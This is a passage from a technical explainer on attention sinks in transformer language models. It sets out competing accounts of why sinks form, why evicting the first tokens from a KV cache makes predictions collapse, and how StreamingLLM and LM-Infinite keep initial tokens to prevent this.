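Guo, Pai and colleagues call such heads active or dormant, depending on whether they contribute much to the current token. They reproduced the behavior in a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. After most tokens, the next token depended only on the current one, so the feed-forward block could predict it without attention. After trigger tokens, the model had to copy the token before the trigger, which required attention. The head learned to copy after triggers and to attend to the start token the rest of the time.

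Attention to the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy. After about 1,000 steps, the model had almost mastered both parts of the task, but attention to the start token kept rising and the token's value vector kept shrinking, which made the dormant state more complete.

Guo, Pai and colleagues also found a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Its activity depends on the kind of text rather than on a particular trigger.

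*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves the no-op account for a task that resembles the behavior of the apostrophe head. Each input starts with a token that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is the trigger. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far except the first. Everywhere else it has to output zero.

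If a one-layer softmax model did this almost perfectly without a sink, then at some position other than the trigger it would have to put substantial weight on a token with content. The output there has to be close to zero, so that token's value must be too. But at the trigger the model has to include the same kind of token in its average, which is impossible if the value matrix has erased its content. So as the model's worst error approaches zero, its attention to the first token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger.

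The argument depends on the attention weights adding up to a fixed total. Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with ReLU, which turns every negative score into zero, and constructed a model that solves the task with no attention to the first token. Trained models behaved as predicted on sequences of 16 tokens. At positions other than the trigger, the softmax model gave the first token nearly all its attention, and the ReLU model gave it almost none.

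For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink forms in at least one layer, at some position. It also requires outputs very close to zero, whereas a real language model can tolerate a small unwanted addition to the residual stream or cancel it in the next feed-forward block. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that Llama or Gemma must have sinks, but it does show that a sink is very useful for a softmax head with this kind of task. The no-op account also predicts that sinks should largely disappear if a head has another way to switch off, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this when they added gates that could scale down each head's output.

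### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues agree that sinks allow heads to do nothing, but argue that sinks also help the whole network by reducing how much each attention block mixes information from different tokens. If the mixing is too strong, the hidden states become more alike with each layer, until the model can no longer tell the tokens apart.

To express this mathematically, they asked how much a small change in the original vector of token i can affect the hidden state of token j after L layers. Their upper bound is

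‖∂hⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂hᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ × Σ (w_L × … × w₂ × w₁)

The left side measures this sensitivity. On the right, C is a constant that limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. The sum runs over all paths information can take from token i to token j, with one step per layer. Each w is the weight of a step, which is the total attention the receiving token gives the sending token across all heads. If a step stays at the same token, the weight also includes a term for the residual stream.

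A three-token text and a two-layer network with one head per layer are enough to show what a sink does. Suppose we change the second token and want to know how strongly that change can affect the third. The change can move to the third token in the first layer and stay there, or it can stay at the second token in the first layer and move to the third in the second layer. With one head, the residual term is 1.

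If attention is spread evenly, the second token gives itself a weight of 1/2 and the third token gives 1/3 to each token. The sum is 1/3 × 4/3 + 3/2 × 1/3, or about 0.94. If both tokens instead give 90% of their attention to the first, the second gives the remaining 10% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the second and 5% to itself. The sum becomes 0.05 × 1.05 + 1.10 × 0.05, or about 0.11, so the sink reduces the bound by a factor of almost nine. Attention to the first token can't pass on the change, because the first token never receives any information from the second.

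The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual sensitivity may be much lower. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would normally change its queries and keys. The formula shows how a sink could limit mixing, but we need an experiment to know how much a sink limits it in a real model.

Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest writer" to "best writer" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which kept the number of tokens the same. They ran both versions through Gemma 7B and measured how far the hidden states of the other tokens moved apart in each layer. When they repeated the comparison without the beginning-of-sequence token, the effect of the changed word spread much more widely. The attention maps also became smoother, with weight distributed over many more tokens.

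This result fits the over-mixing account, but it comes from only one pair of prompts, and removing the beginning-of-sequence token may do more than increase mixing. In another experiment, Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had this token at the start. When they removed it after training, the sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which raises perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. If Gemma depends on its own token to a similar degree, the Shakespeare test compares a working model with a badly damaged one, and the damage could explain the wider spread.

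The same training experiments show that a special token isn't necessary for a sink to form. A model trained without one at the start formed a sink at whatever token came first, with a sink rate of about 65%. Its loss was 2.70, almost the same as that of the model with the stronger sink.

If sinks protect against over-mixing, models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues found this in models with about 120 million parameters, each trained on 5 billion tokens. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. (They also found stronger sinks in larger models of the Llama 3.1 family.)

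Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with their 7-billion-parameter models when they varied which positions' predictions counted toward the training loss. The sink rate was 42.1% when positions 1 to 256 counted and 46.0% when positions 1 to 4,096 counted, so the maximum length made little difference. But the rate fell to 13.0% when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and to 1.2% when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 counted.

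This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the over-mixing account. A model that makes all its predictions after a long text should need the most protection from mixing, yet these models had the fewest sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead suggest that sinks help certain heads attend to nearby words and ignore distant ones, which is most useful for a model that also has to predict well from short contexts.

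The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because they used models of very different sizes, and one changed the length of the training texts while the other changed which predictions counted. Training models of the same size in both ways would show which of these differences matters.

### Storage and tags

A third possibility is that the sink holds something useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues favor a limited version of this idea, in which models use certain tokens to store constants. The first token is suitable because it is always available, as are periods and newlines because overwriting them loses little meaning. The constants may be written only after a few layers so that attention can first copy the tokens' meaning elsewhere.

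The first token cannot store a summary of the text because it never attends to anything after it. If it is a beginning-of-sequence token, its hidden states are the same in every text. A period later in the text could in principle hold a summary of what came before it, but once it has a massive activation, normalization removes most of the differences between it and other tokens with massive activations.

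A constant can still be useful as a label. Tokens that attend strongly to the sink receive more of its value vector than other tokens, and a later layer could use this difference to tell the two groups apart. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) call this mechanism "catch, tag, release", because the sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, tags them with its value vector and releases them to later layers. The value vector must be large enough for those layers to detect. In Gemma's apostrophe head it is tiny, so tagging is unlikely there, but other heads may work differently.

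### Telling the accounts apart

The no-op and over-mixing accounts are largely compatible. A head that attends to a token whose value vector is near zero adds little to the residual stream and passes on little information from other tokens. The accounts differ on which of these benefits causes models to develop sinks.

The one-layer models of Guo, Pai and colleagues and of Ran-Milo developed strong sinks even though they had no further layers in which the effects of mixing could build up, so over-mixing can't be the only cause. It could still explain why large models have so many more sinks than a few specialized heads would seem to require.

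Setting massive activations to zero can't distinguish the no-op account from the storage account, because it changes both the sink's key and its value. A better test would replace only the value and keep the key, so that the attention weights stayed the same. If the sink is a no-op, setting its value to exactly zero should do little harm, while replacing it with a long vector should do a lot of harm. If later layers read the value as a constant or a label, setting it to zero should be harmful. If the sink only limits mixing, any constant value should work once the later layers have adapted to it, because a constant carries no information from one token to another.

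## Why predictions collapse when the first tokens are evicted

Evicting a sink can harm predictions even when its value vector is near zero and it adds almost nothing to a head's output. Xiao and colleagues trace the harm to the softmax. The initial tokens account for a large part of the softmax's denominator, so removing them shifts all the other attention weights away from the values they had in training. We can calculate this shift exactly for a single head.

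### One head, before and after

Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of a, so that the other tokens in the cache share the remaining 1 − a. Let v be the sink's value vector, and let r be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by the attention each one receives. The head's output is

o = a·v + (1 − a)·r

Eviction deletes the sink's key and value but doesn't touch the query or the other keys. The exponentials of the other scores therefore stay the same, as *PeekKV* (2026) points out in its analysis of eviction, and only the sink's term drops out of the softmax sum. The sum shrinks to 1 − a times its old size, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The output becomes r, and solving the equation above for r gives

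o′ = (o − a·v) / (1 − a)

This is exact, and *DropKV* (2026) proves a version for any number of evicted tokens. When v is close to zero, o′ is approximately o divided by 1 − a, so the output grows but keeps its direction.

Suppose a cache holds one sink and 1,023 recent tokens, and the recent tokens all have equal scores. If the sink receives 75% of the attention, each recent token receives 0.024%. After the sink is evicted, each recent token receives 1/1,023, or 0.098%, and the output is four times as large. If the sink had received 95%, the output would become 20 times as large.

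| Sink's weight | Sink's lead in attention score | Weight of each recent token before eviction | Growth of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.088% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 6.9 | 0.049% | 2 times |
| 75% | 8.0 | 0.024% | 4 times |
| 95% | 9.9 | 0.0049% | 20 times |
| 99% | 11.5 | 0.00098% | 100 times |

After eviction, the output is r in every row, so the growth factor is large where the original output was small. Since r is an average of value vectors, it can't be longer than the longest of them. If the 1,023 value vectors pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and r would be about 1/32 as long as a typical one. If they share a component, the average preserves it. How much a head disturbs the residual stream after eviction therefore depends on the recent tokens' value vectors as well as on the sink's weight.

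### From one head to the whole network

Eviction most increases the output of heads that were contributing least. These dormant heads put nearly all their attention on the sink, so once it is gone they add a diffuse average of the recent tokens' values to the residual stream. Heads that are active for the current token hardly change their output because they give the sink little weight.

Suppose one active head gives the sink 10% of its attention, while ten dormant heads each give it 95%. For simplicity, let r have length 1 in every head and let the heads write in perpendicular directions. Before eviction, the active head's output has length 0.9 and the dormant heads' combined output has length 0.16. After eviction, the lengths are 1 and 3.2. The ratio of the active head's useful output to the dormant heads' output drops from almost 6 to less than a third.

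Because the first token of Llama-2-7B holds so much attention in most layers, eviction changes hundreds of the model's 1,024 heads at once.

The altered hidden state passes into the same layer's feed-forward block and then into the next layer. The next layer normalizes it to a fixed length, so whatever the dormant heads added shrinks everything else in it. That layer then computes its queries, keys and values from the result, and it has lost its own sink too. Later layers had no reason to learn to correct such an error, because it never occurred during training.

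The error also accumulates in the cache. Just after the first eviction, the remaining keys and values are still sound because the model computed them while the sink was present. Each new token then adds keys and values computed from disturbed hidden states. After about another thousand tokens, a 1,024-token cache contains only entries computed after the eviction.

Barbero and colleagues measured a related effect in Gemma 7B, using addition problems of increasing length. They recorded how far the final layer's hidden states lay from their average. The states were much closer together without the beginning-of-sequence token than with it, and this difference grew with prompt length. They left the token out from the start instead of evicting it midway, but the result is consistent with many heads starting to write averages of the text.

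Window attention doesn't produce a new sink. Once the first token is evicted, the second is the oldest in the cache, but its key was computed when it was an ordinary token that could attend to the first. But in a sliding window with re-computation, the oldest token can attend only to itself, so it should become a sink just as the first token of any text does. This would explain why re-computation works even though it discards the same earlier text.

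A test by Han and colleagues confirms that discarding old text is not in itself harmful. They hid a passkey at a random place in a long distracting text, cut the text to its last 4,000 or so tokens, and asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for the passkey. The model found it in 66.0% of 6,000-token texts and 27.3% of 16,000-token texts. The chance that the passkey survived the cut was about 67% for the shorter texts and 25% for the longer ones, so the model must have found it nearly every time it was there.

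### Unseen distances, unseen numbers and a separate region

Han and colleagues named three factors behind the failure of models on long texts.

One cause is distances between tokens that the model did not see in training. If a relative position scheme keeps distinguishing more distances as a text grows, some attention scores provably grow without limit. In Llama-2, the highest scores rose substantially on research papers once the text passed the training length of 4,096 tokens.

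Another is unseen numbers of tokens. If all scores stay between −B and B, a head has to spread its attention more widely as the text gets longer. Han and colleagues measured the spread by its entropy, which is 0 when one token receives everything and ln n when n tokens receive equal shares. They showed that

entropy ≥ ln n − 2B

so it rises without limit as n grows. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens raises this minimum by 0.69.

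The remaining factor is that the initial tokens occupy a separate region. In a later version of their paper, Han and colleagues repeated their projection of hidden states, using the second layer of Llama-2 and 32 texts. Tokens from roughly the first 25 positions formed two tight clusters, far from all other tokens. Without the initial tokens, an attention head's output can't reach the region where those tokens' values lie, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

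The massive activations that Llama-2-7B produces in its second layer could explain this picture, because a projection that preserves the largest differences would place tokens with these activations far from the rest. The two clusters may correspond to the first token and the first period or newline, but that is a guess.

Unseen distances and token counts explain well why dense attention fails. On research papers, Llama-2's perplexity rose from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000. These two factors can't explain why window attention fails, because it keeps both within the range used in training. Of the three factors, only the separate region applies to window attention.

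To check that all three matter, Han and colleagues ran the original LLaMA on texts of 8,000 tokens with parts of their method switched off. Keeping only the recent tokens gave the second-highest loss. When they also kept the initial tokens but did not limit the distances, the loss rose sharply as soon as the text passed the training length. When they limited the distances but let each token attend to the whole text, the loss kept climbing. The loss stayed stable only with the full method. In a separate test on texts of 16,000 tokens, the average loss was 6.43 with no initial tokens in the cache (a perplexity of about 620) and 1.03 with one (about 2.8).

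### Two descriptions of the same error

*MomentKV* (2026), another paper on eviction, splits the error into two parts, which helps in comparing the diagnoses. For a single sink, the split is

o − o′ = a · (v − r)

Here a is the attention lost, and v − r is the difference between what the evicted token supplied and what the remaining tokens supply. Xiao and colleagues emphasize a, while Han and colleagues emphasize v − r. A large error requires both, so if v equaled r, a head could lose a token that received 95% of its attention without any change in its output.

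When v is close to zero, the two diagnoses are nearly the same. During training, the head could produce anything from almost zero to r by varying the sink's weight. Without the sink, it can produce only r, so it can no longer produce the near-zero output that a dormant head should have.

The diagnoses would differ if later layers also used the initial tokens' values as information about position. The newline experiment doesn't show whether they do, because newlines in the first four positions would carry the same positional signal. Llama-2 performs as well when its massive activations are replaced with their averages, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a signal that marks the start of the text would be the same in every text. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the attention weights and the values separately.

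*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) describes such a comparison, though in a model that generates robot actions. One intervention masked the beginning-of-sequence token, which shifts its attention weight to the other tokens, as eviction does. The other set the token's value to zero and left the attention weights unchanged. Masking changed the final action less than zeroing the value did from all 15 starting states, so the token's value evidently matters in this model.

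Masking caused the larger change inside the attention heads on average, but the smaller change in the action. (The average leaves out positions where the token held more than 99.99% of a head's attention, which are about half of the positions in layer 1.) This is a good reason not to infer the final damage directly from the factor 1/(1 − a). Language models whose sinks have tiny values may behave quite differently, so the next step would be to run the same comparison in Llama-2.

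### How uneven the damage is

Xiao and colleagues measured the perplexity of four models with window attention on 400,000 tokens from the PG19 books. The table compares these results with those from a cache of the same size that keeps the first four tokens. The last column divides the window-attention perplexity by the other perplexity, which gives the factor by which the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls when the first tokens are evicted.

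| Model | Window attention | Perplexity | With four initial tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0+4096 | 3359.95 | 9.59 | 350 |
| MPT-7B | 0+2048 | 460.29 | 14.99 | 31 |
| Pythia-12B | 0+2048 | 21.62 | 12.09 | 1.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 0+2048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 1.5 |

When the first tokens are evicted, predictions collapse in Llama-2 and MPT. In Pythia and Falcon, they get clearly worse but don't collapse. Later papers tend to generalize from the bad cases. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), for example, describes the degradation as catastrophic for language models in general, even though Pythia and Falcon are exceptions.

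Neither the position scheme nor model size can fully explain the spread. Llama-2, Pythia and Falcon all use rotary embeddings, yet they are affected to different degrees. Pythia-12B is the largest model in the table and one of the least affected, while the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat failed almost completely in another test. Xiao and colleagues gave it science questions from the ARC benchmark. On the easier set, it answered 91.29% correctly when it received the questions one at a time, but only 0.12% when it received them in a continuous stream with window attention.

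The models' sinks may differ in strength. The growth factor rises so steeply with the sink's share of attention that moderate differences would be enough. After eviction, heads that gave the sink half their attention would double their output, while heads that gave it 95% would multiply theirs by 20. Testing this conjecture would require the sink's weight in long texts for all four models, but Xiao and colleagues report it only for Llama-2-7B.

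Another conjecture is that some models have substitute sinks. If a model also uses common punctuation marks as sinks, the window will always contain a few. Llama-2-70B provides some evidence against this, since it also has massive activations at punctuation marks, yet its chat version did no better than the smaller chat models.

Training may also affect how much predictions degrade. Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models on the same data with the Pythia recipe, but gave one an extra trainable token at the start of every text. On a PG19 book with a cache of only the 1,024 most recent tokens, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 27.87, about 1.5 times its perplexity when the cache included four initial tokens. The model trained with the extra token had a perplexity of 1,235, nearly 70 times its value when the initial tokens were kept. A model that always sees the same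 token in the same place evidently learns to depend on it more. The ordinary model was also about as robust to losing the initial tokens as Pythia-12B, so robustness may depend more on the training recipe than on size.

### Removing the beginning-of-sequence token

Barbero and colleagues studied this dependence by training models that differed in where the beginning-of-sequence token appeared in the training data. Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of fixed length. In some of the models, a token could attend to everything before it in the piece, including earlier documents, while in others it could attend only to its own document. Two models always had the beginning-of-sequence token in the first position of the piece, where every later token could attend to it.

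All the models had about 120 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens in pieces of 2,048. Barbero and colleagues then tested each on 100 texts, with and without the marker at the start. (For the model in the first row, which never saw a separate beginning-of-sequence token, they used its end-of-document marker.)

| Beginning-of-sequence token in training | Tokens could attend to | Sink rate with marker | Sink rate without | Loss with marker | Loss without |
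|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole piece | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Always first in the piece | Whole piece | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Before each document | Own document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Always first in the piece | Own document and the marker | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

The two models with a fixed marker lost their sinks and most of their ability to predict, and their perplexity rose by factors of about 130 and 165. The perplexity of the other two hardly changed. In the model that had a marker before each document, the sink rate fell by 33 percentage points but the loss rose by only 0.01, so a model can evidently predict almost as well with far fewer sinks than it normally has.

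These tests remove the marker before the model reads anything, so another token can become the sink. Eviction happens after the model has computed all the other keys, which is too late for another token to take over. The two robust models might therefore still do badly with window attention.

Depending on a fixed marker can make a model fragile, but that probably isn't why Llama-2 suffers more than Falcon. The sources disagree about how Llama-2's developers used the marker. Xiao and colleagues state that the first position in its training pieces usually held a random token, whereas *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes the beginning-of-sequence token in LLaMA models as always visible at the start. Llama-2's behavior fits Xiao and colleagues' description better. Almost any token in the first position produces a massive activation in Llama-2-13B, and newlines work there nearly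 as well as the original tokens. A model that depended on one particular marker would have failed both tests.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* also points out that Mistral models differ in being trained with a sliding window, so the later tokens of a long text can't attend to the first token. These models have to learn to predict without it, so evicting it would probably do less harm, though this too is conjecture.

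### Eviction in newer models

*ValueDiff* (2026) reports lower sink rates in recent models that normalize their queries and keys, limit the size of their scores or include a learned sink. If an ordinary first token holds only 10% of a head's attention, evicting it increases the head's output by a factor of 1.1, so window attention should do less damage.

Accuracy still drops sharply in Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. *SWAA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of it, one that writes out its reasoning before it answers and one that answers directly, on questions about chat histories averaging 24,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a window of about 2,000 tokens.

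| While reading the prompt, tokens attend to | While answering, tokens attend to | With reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| Window | Window | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Window and first 10 tokens | Window and first 10 tokens | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Window | Everything | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Window and first 10 tokens | Everything | 38.2 | 20.6 |

The drop from 73.0% to 3.2% can't be attributed to losing the sink alone, because the window also hides most of the chat history. The last two rows make a better comparison. In both, the model can attend to the entire history while it answers, and the only difference is whether the prompt's tokens could attend to the first ten tokens while the model processed the prompt. Those ten tokens are very unlikely to contain the answers, but access to them more than tripled the reasoning version's score.

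But the effect depends on the task. On LongBench-V2, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning version scored 26.2% without the first ten tokens and 25.8% with them, again with full attention while answering. Guessing would score 25%, so there was little room to see a difference. On the chat histories, the version that answers directly gained much less than the reasoning version.

Yu and colleagues then trained the models briefly with window attention on about 16,000 long texts, adjusting only the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. When the retrained reasoning version could attend to everything while answering, it scored 57.9% without the first ten tokens and 59.0% with them. The direct version scored 42.0% without them and 41.4% with them. They conclude that training changed the attention weights so the models no longer relied heavily on their sinks.

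## How keeping a few initial tokens repairs the cache

Yu and colleagues retrained their models until the models could predict without sinks, while Xiao and colleagues left the model unchanged and kept the sinks in the cache. Their method, StreamingLLM, works like window attention except that it never evicts the first four tokens of the text. An attention head with little to add can therefore still put most of its attention on the sink.

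### The StreamingLLM algorithm

The program does the following in every layer:

1. Fill the cache. Until the cache is full, store the key and value of every token, as dense attention does.
2. Pin the first four tokens, so that they stay in the cache for the rest of the text.
3. When a new token arrives and the cache is full, evict the oldest token that isn't pinned.
4. Add the new token's key and value.
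5. Assign positions by counting through the cache from 0, ignoring the gap that the evicted tokens left.
6. Compute the new token's attention over everything in the cache, using these positions. Then return to step 3 for the next token.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate this on their slides with a cache that holds eight tokens, including the new one. Token numbering starts at 0.

| New token | Evicted at this step | Tokens in the cache | Assigned positions |
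|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 to 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 to 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 to 7 |

A 4+1020 cache works the same way, with 1,020 places for recent tokens instead of four.

Because the method needs no training, software makers adopted it quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it to its tools by October 2023, Hugging Face to its widely used Transformers library that December, and NVIDIA to its TensorRT-LLM software in January 2024. The same account includes a short program for the cache, but it covers only the eviction rule, not step 5.

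### Why positions are counted inside the cache

When token 9 arrives in the example, the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Together with token 9, they take positions 0 to 7 instead of their positions in the original text, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

These models use only the distances between tokens. In the original text, token 9 is 9, 8, 7 and 6 places from the initial tokens and 3, 2 and 1 from the recent ones. The distances within the cache are 7, 6, 5 and 4 for the initial tokens and still 3, 2 and 1 for the recent ones. The rule therefore changes only the distances to the initial tokens.

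Measuring distance by position in the cache makes a great difference in a long text. At token 1,000,000, the first token is a million places back in the text, but in a 4+1020 cache its distance is always 1,023. Llama-2's training included no distance above 4,095, so its heads might not attend to a sink a million places away. Xiao and colleagues call the rule crucial. The best evidence comes from Han and colleagues' test on LLaMA, in which keeping the initial tokens without limiting their distance failed as soon as the text passed the training length.

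(In MIT News' *A new way to let AI chatbots converse all day without crashing*, the rule appears the wrong way round, with token 6 keeping position 6 after the eviction of token 5. In the paper's example, token 6 moves to position 4.)

With rotary embeddings, a program normally rotates each key once, by the angle for its position, and caches the result. In StreamingLLM, however, a recent token's position drops by one at every step after the cache has filled. If a pair of coordinates rotates by 10 degrees per position, token 8's key needs a rotation of 70 degrees when the token arrives, 60 degrees when token 9 arrives and 50 degrees when token 10 arrives. Xiao and colleagues therefore cache the keys before rotation and, at each step, rotate them by the angles for their current positions. The values need no rotation.

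ALiBi is easier to adapt because it doesn't change the keys. The program only has to compute the distance penalty from positions in the cache. If it used original positions, the penalty would jump at the gap left by the evicted tokens, and the model would soon lose its sink almost as completely as if the program had evicted it. Even at a slope of 1/256, a first token 20,000 places back would have its score reduced by 78, which divides its exponential by about 10³⁴. With cache positions, the reduction in a cache of 1,024 tokens is always 4.

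### How many initial tokens are enough

Xiao and colleagues varied how many initial tokens they pinned while keeping the total cache size fixed, at 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the other models. The table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens from the PG19 books.

| Model | 1 initial token | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| Falcon-7B | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
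| MPT-7B | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |

In Llama-2, keeping the first token in the cache lowers the average loss from 8.12 to 2.47, which is 96% of the improvement from keeping the first eight. Keeping the second token lowers the loss by another 0.12, the third and fourth together by 0.09, and the next four by less than 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that keeping one or two initial tokens does not fully restore a model's performance, but keeping four generally does. In the table, one or two tokens fall short only for Llama-2. Falcon and MPT recover with one token, and Pythia's perplexity is lowest with one. Pinning four in every model is still a sensible default, since three extra tokens take up almost no room in a cache of thousands.

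Small differences in these figures may mean little. In a separate test of cache sizes, Llama-2-7B had a better perplexity with a 4+2044 cache (9.08) than with one twice that size (9.59). Falcon's perplexity with a 4+2044 cache is 12.12 in the table above but 12.84 in the separate test. Llama-2's improvement from 11.88 to 9.59 is larger than either discrepancy, so it is probably real.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a constant first token in training. A model trained with the same first token every time can use it as its only sink, but if the first token varies, the model may learn to spread that role over several positions.

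The four models only weakly support this. According to Xiao and colleagues, none had a constant first token, yet three needed only one initial token, so something else must distinguish Llama-2 from the others.

The 160-million-parameter models trained for the study provide a more direct test. On one PG19 book with a 1,024-token cache, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 18.49 when the cache kept one initial token and 18.05 when it kept two or four. The model trained with an extra constant token reached 18.01 with that as the only initial token kept. The effect is in the predicted direction but small. Keeping a second token lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.02, about a fifth of the reduction for Llama-2, and keeping a third and fourth didn't lower it further.

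Xiao and colleagues also trained a model with two extra tokens at the start of every text. Its perplexity was 25.73 when the cache included only one of them and 18.05 when it included both. The model needed both even though the first was constant. It seems that a model learns to depend on however many fixed tokens its training data supply, and that a constant first token doesn't always lead to a single sink.

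Massive activations may be another reason Llama-2-7B is the exception. It has them at the first token and at the first period or newline, while MPT has them only at the first token. Pinning one token would keep MPT's only sink but let Llama-2-7B's second sink leave the cache. Pinning four or eight would also keep the second sink if the first period or newline came that early, as in a book that opens with a short title line. If this conjecture is right, Llama-2-13B, which has massive activations only at the first token, should recover with one pinned token.

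### LM-Infinite's mask and distance cap

Han and colleagues identified three causes of failure, which led them to nearly the same method, LM-Infinite. It limits which tokens a head can attend to and how far away those tokens can appear.

The limit on tokens is a mask that admits the first few tokens of the text and the L most recent ones, where L is the length of the training texts. On an attention map, the admitted cells form a vertical strip at the left edge and a diagonal band, so Han and colleagues call the mask Λ-shaped, after the Greek letter lambda. The limit on distance replaces the true distance d with

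d′ = min(d, L)

Recent tokens are never more than L places away, so the cap affects only the initial ones. For Llama-2, an initial token counts as 4,096 places back whether the true distance is 5,000 or a million.

With rotary embeddings, the program leaves the keys of the initial tokens unrotated and compares them with a copy of the query rotated by the angle for position L. The recent tokens keep their ordinary rotation. This works because only the difference between the query's rotation and the key's matters, and it avoids rotating every cached key again at each step. With ALiBi, the program stops increasing the penalty at distance L.

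StreamingLLM keeps the initial tokens in order, so in a 4+1020 cache they are at distances of 1,023, 1,022, 1,021 and 1,020 from the newest token, while LM-Infinite gives them all the same distance. LM-Infinite also adds the initial tokens to a window that is already as long as the training texts, so a head attends to slightly more tokens than it ever did in training.

These differences hardly matter when only a handful of initial tokens are kept. Han and colleagues recommend keeping 5 to 100. On research papers of 16,000 tokens, the average loss was 1.03 with one or two initial tokens and 1.02 with 10 or 100. It rose to 1.81 with 1,000 and to 4.96 with 2,000, which is a perplexity of about 143. The loss may rise because thousands of tokens treated as being at the same distance lose their order, and because the head has to spread its attention over far more tokens than in training.

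The main comparison covers research papers and OpenWebText2, a collection drawn from Reddit submissions. The table gives perplexity around each position in the text. (Llama-2 without LM-Infinite stopped producing valid numbers a little beyond 10,000 tokens, and few of the Reddit texts reach 32,000.)

| Texts | Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Llama-2 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 8,500 | Invalid | Invalid |
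| Research papers | Llama-2 with LM-Infinite | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| Research papers | MPT-7B | 5.5 | 250 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| Research papers | MPT-7B with LM-Infinite | 5.7 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| OpenWebText2 | Llama-2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6,500 | Invalid | – |
| OpenWebText2 | Llama-2 with LM-Infinite | 6.1 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 | – |
| OpenWebText2 | MPT-7B | 8.3 | 130 | 190 | 130 | – |
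| OpenWebText2 | MPT-7B with LM-Infinite | 8.5 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 8.9 | – |

LM-Infinite clearly prevents the collapse in both models, but the smaller differences are harder to interpret. At 2,000 tokens, Llama-2's window still covers the whole text and the cap has no effect, so the two Llama-2 rows should match. Their values on research papers are 3.4 and 4.3, which suggests that something other than the method can cause differences of about one point.

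The training length of MPT-7B is also uncertain. Han and colleagues give it as 4,000 tokens, while the cache sizes that Xiao and colleagues chose imply 2,048. The table fits 2,048 better, because the unmodified model has already collapsed at 4,000 tokens.

MPT-7B-Storywriter, a version of MPT-7B trained further on texts of 65,000 tokens, did better than MPT-7B with LM-Infinite on most of the longer texts. At 16,000 tokens of OpenWebText2, its perplexity was 5.1, compared with 8.9 for MPT-7B with LM-Infinite. Training on long texts therefore still has an advantage, though it takes much more compute.

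When perplexity was low, the output was also readable. Han and colleagues gave Llama-2 excerpts of various lengths from research papers and had it write the next 100 tokens. They compared these with the real continuation using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. After 8,000 tokens, the unmodified model wrote nonsense and scored 0. With LM-Infinite it scored 23.9, not far below the 26.9 it reached after 2,000 tokens.

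Each head can optionally also attend to the five highest-scoring tokens between the initial and recent ones. Han and colleagues treat these tokens as if they were half the training length away and use them only above the fifth layer. With this addition, Llama-2-7B-Chat found a hidden passkey in 79.1% of 16,000-token texts, compared with 27.3% when it received only the end of the text. But choosing the five tokens requires storing and scoring all the tokens in between, so the cache no longer has a fixed size.

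### The claim of 200 million tokens

Han and colleagues also ran Llama-2 with LM-Infinite on a text of 200 million tokens, and the model's loss stayed low to the end. They made the text by joining research papers drawn at random, with repeats allowed.

The run shows that errors do not build up in the cache over a very long time. It is much weaker evidence about long texts in the ordinary sense, because a head attends to the same number of tokens at the same distances at token 200,000,000 as at token 10,000. Once the method is stable over several windows, there is therefore little reason for it to fail later.

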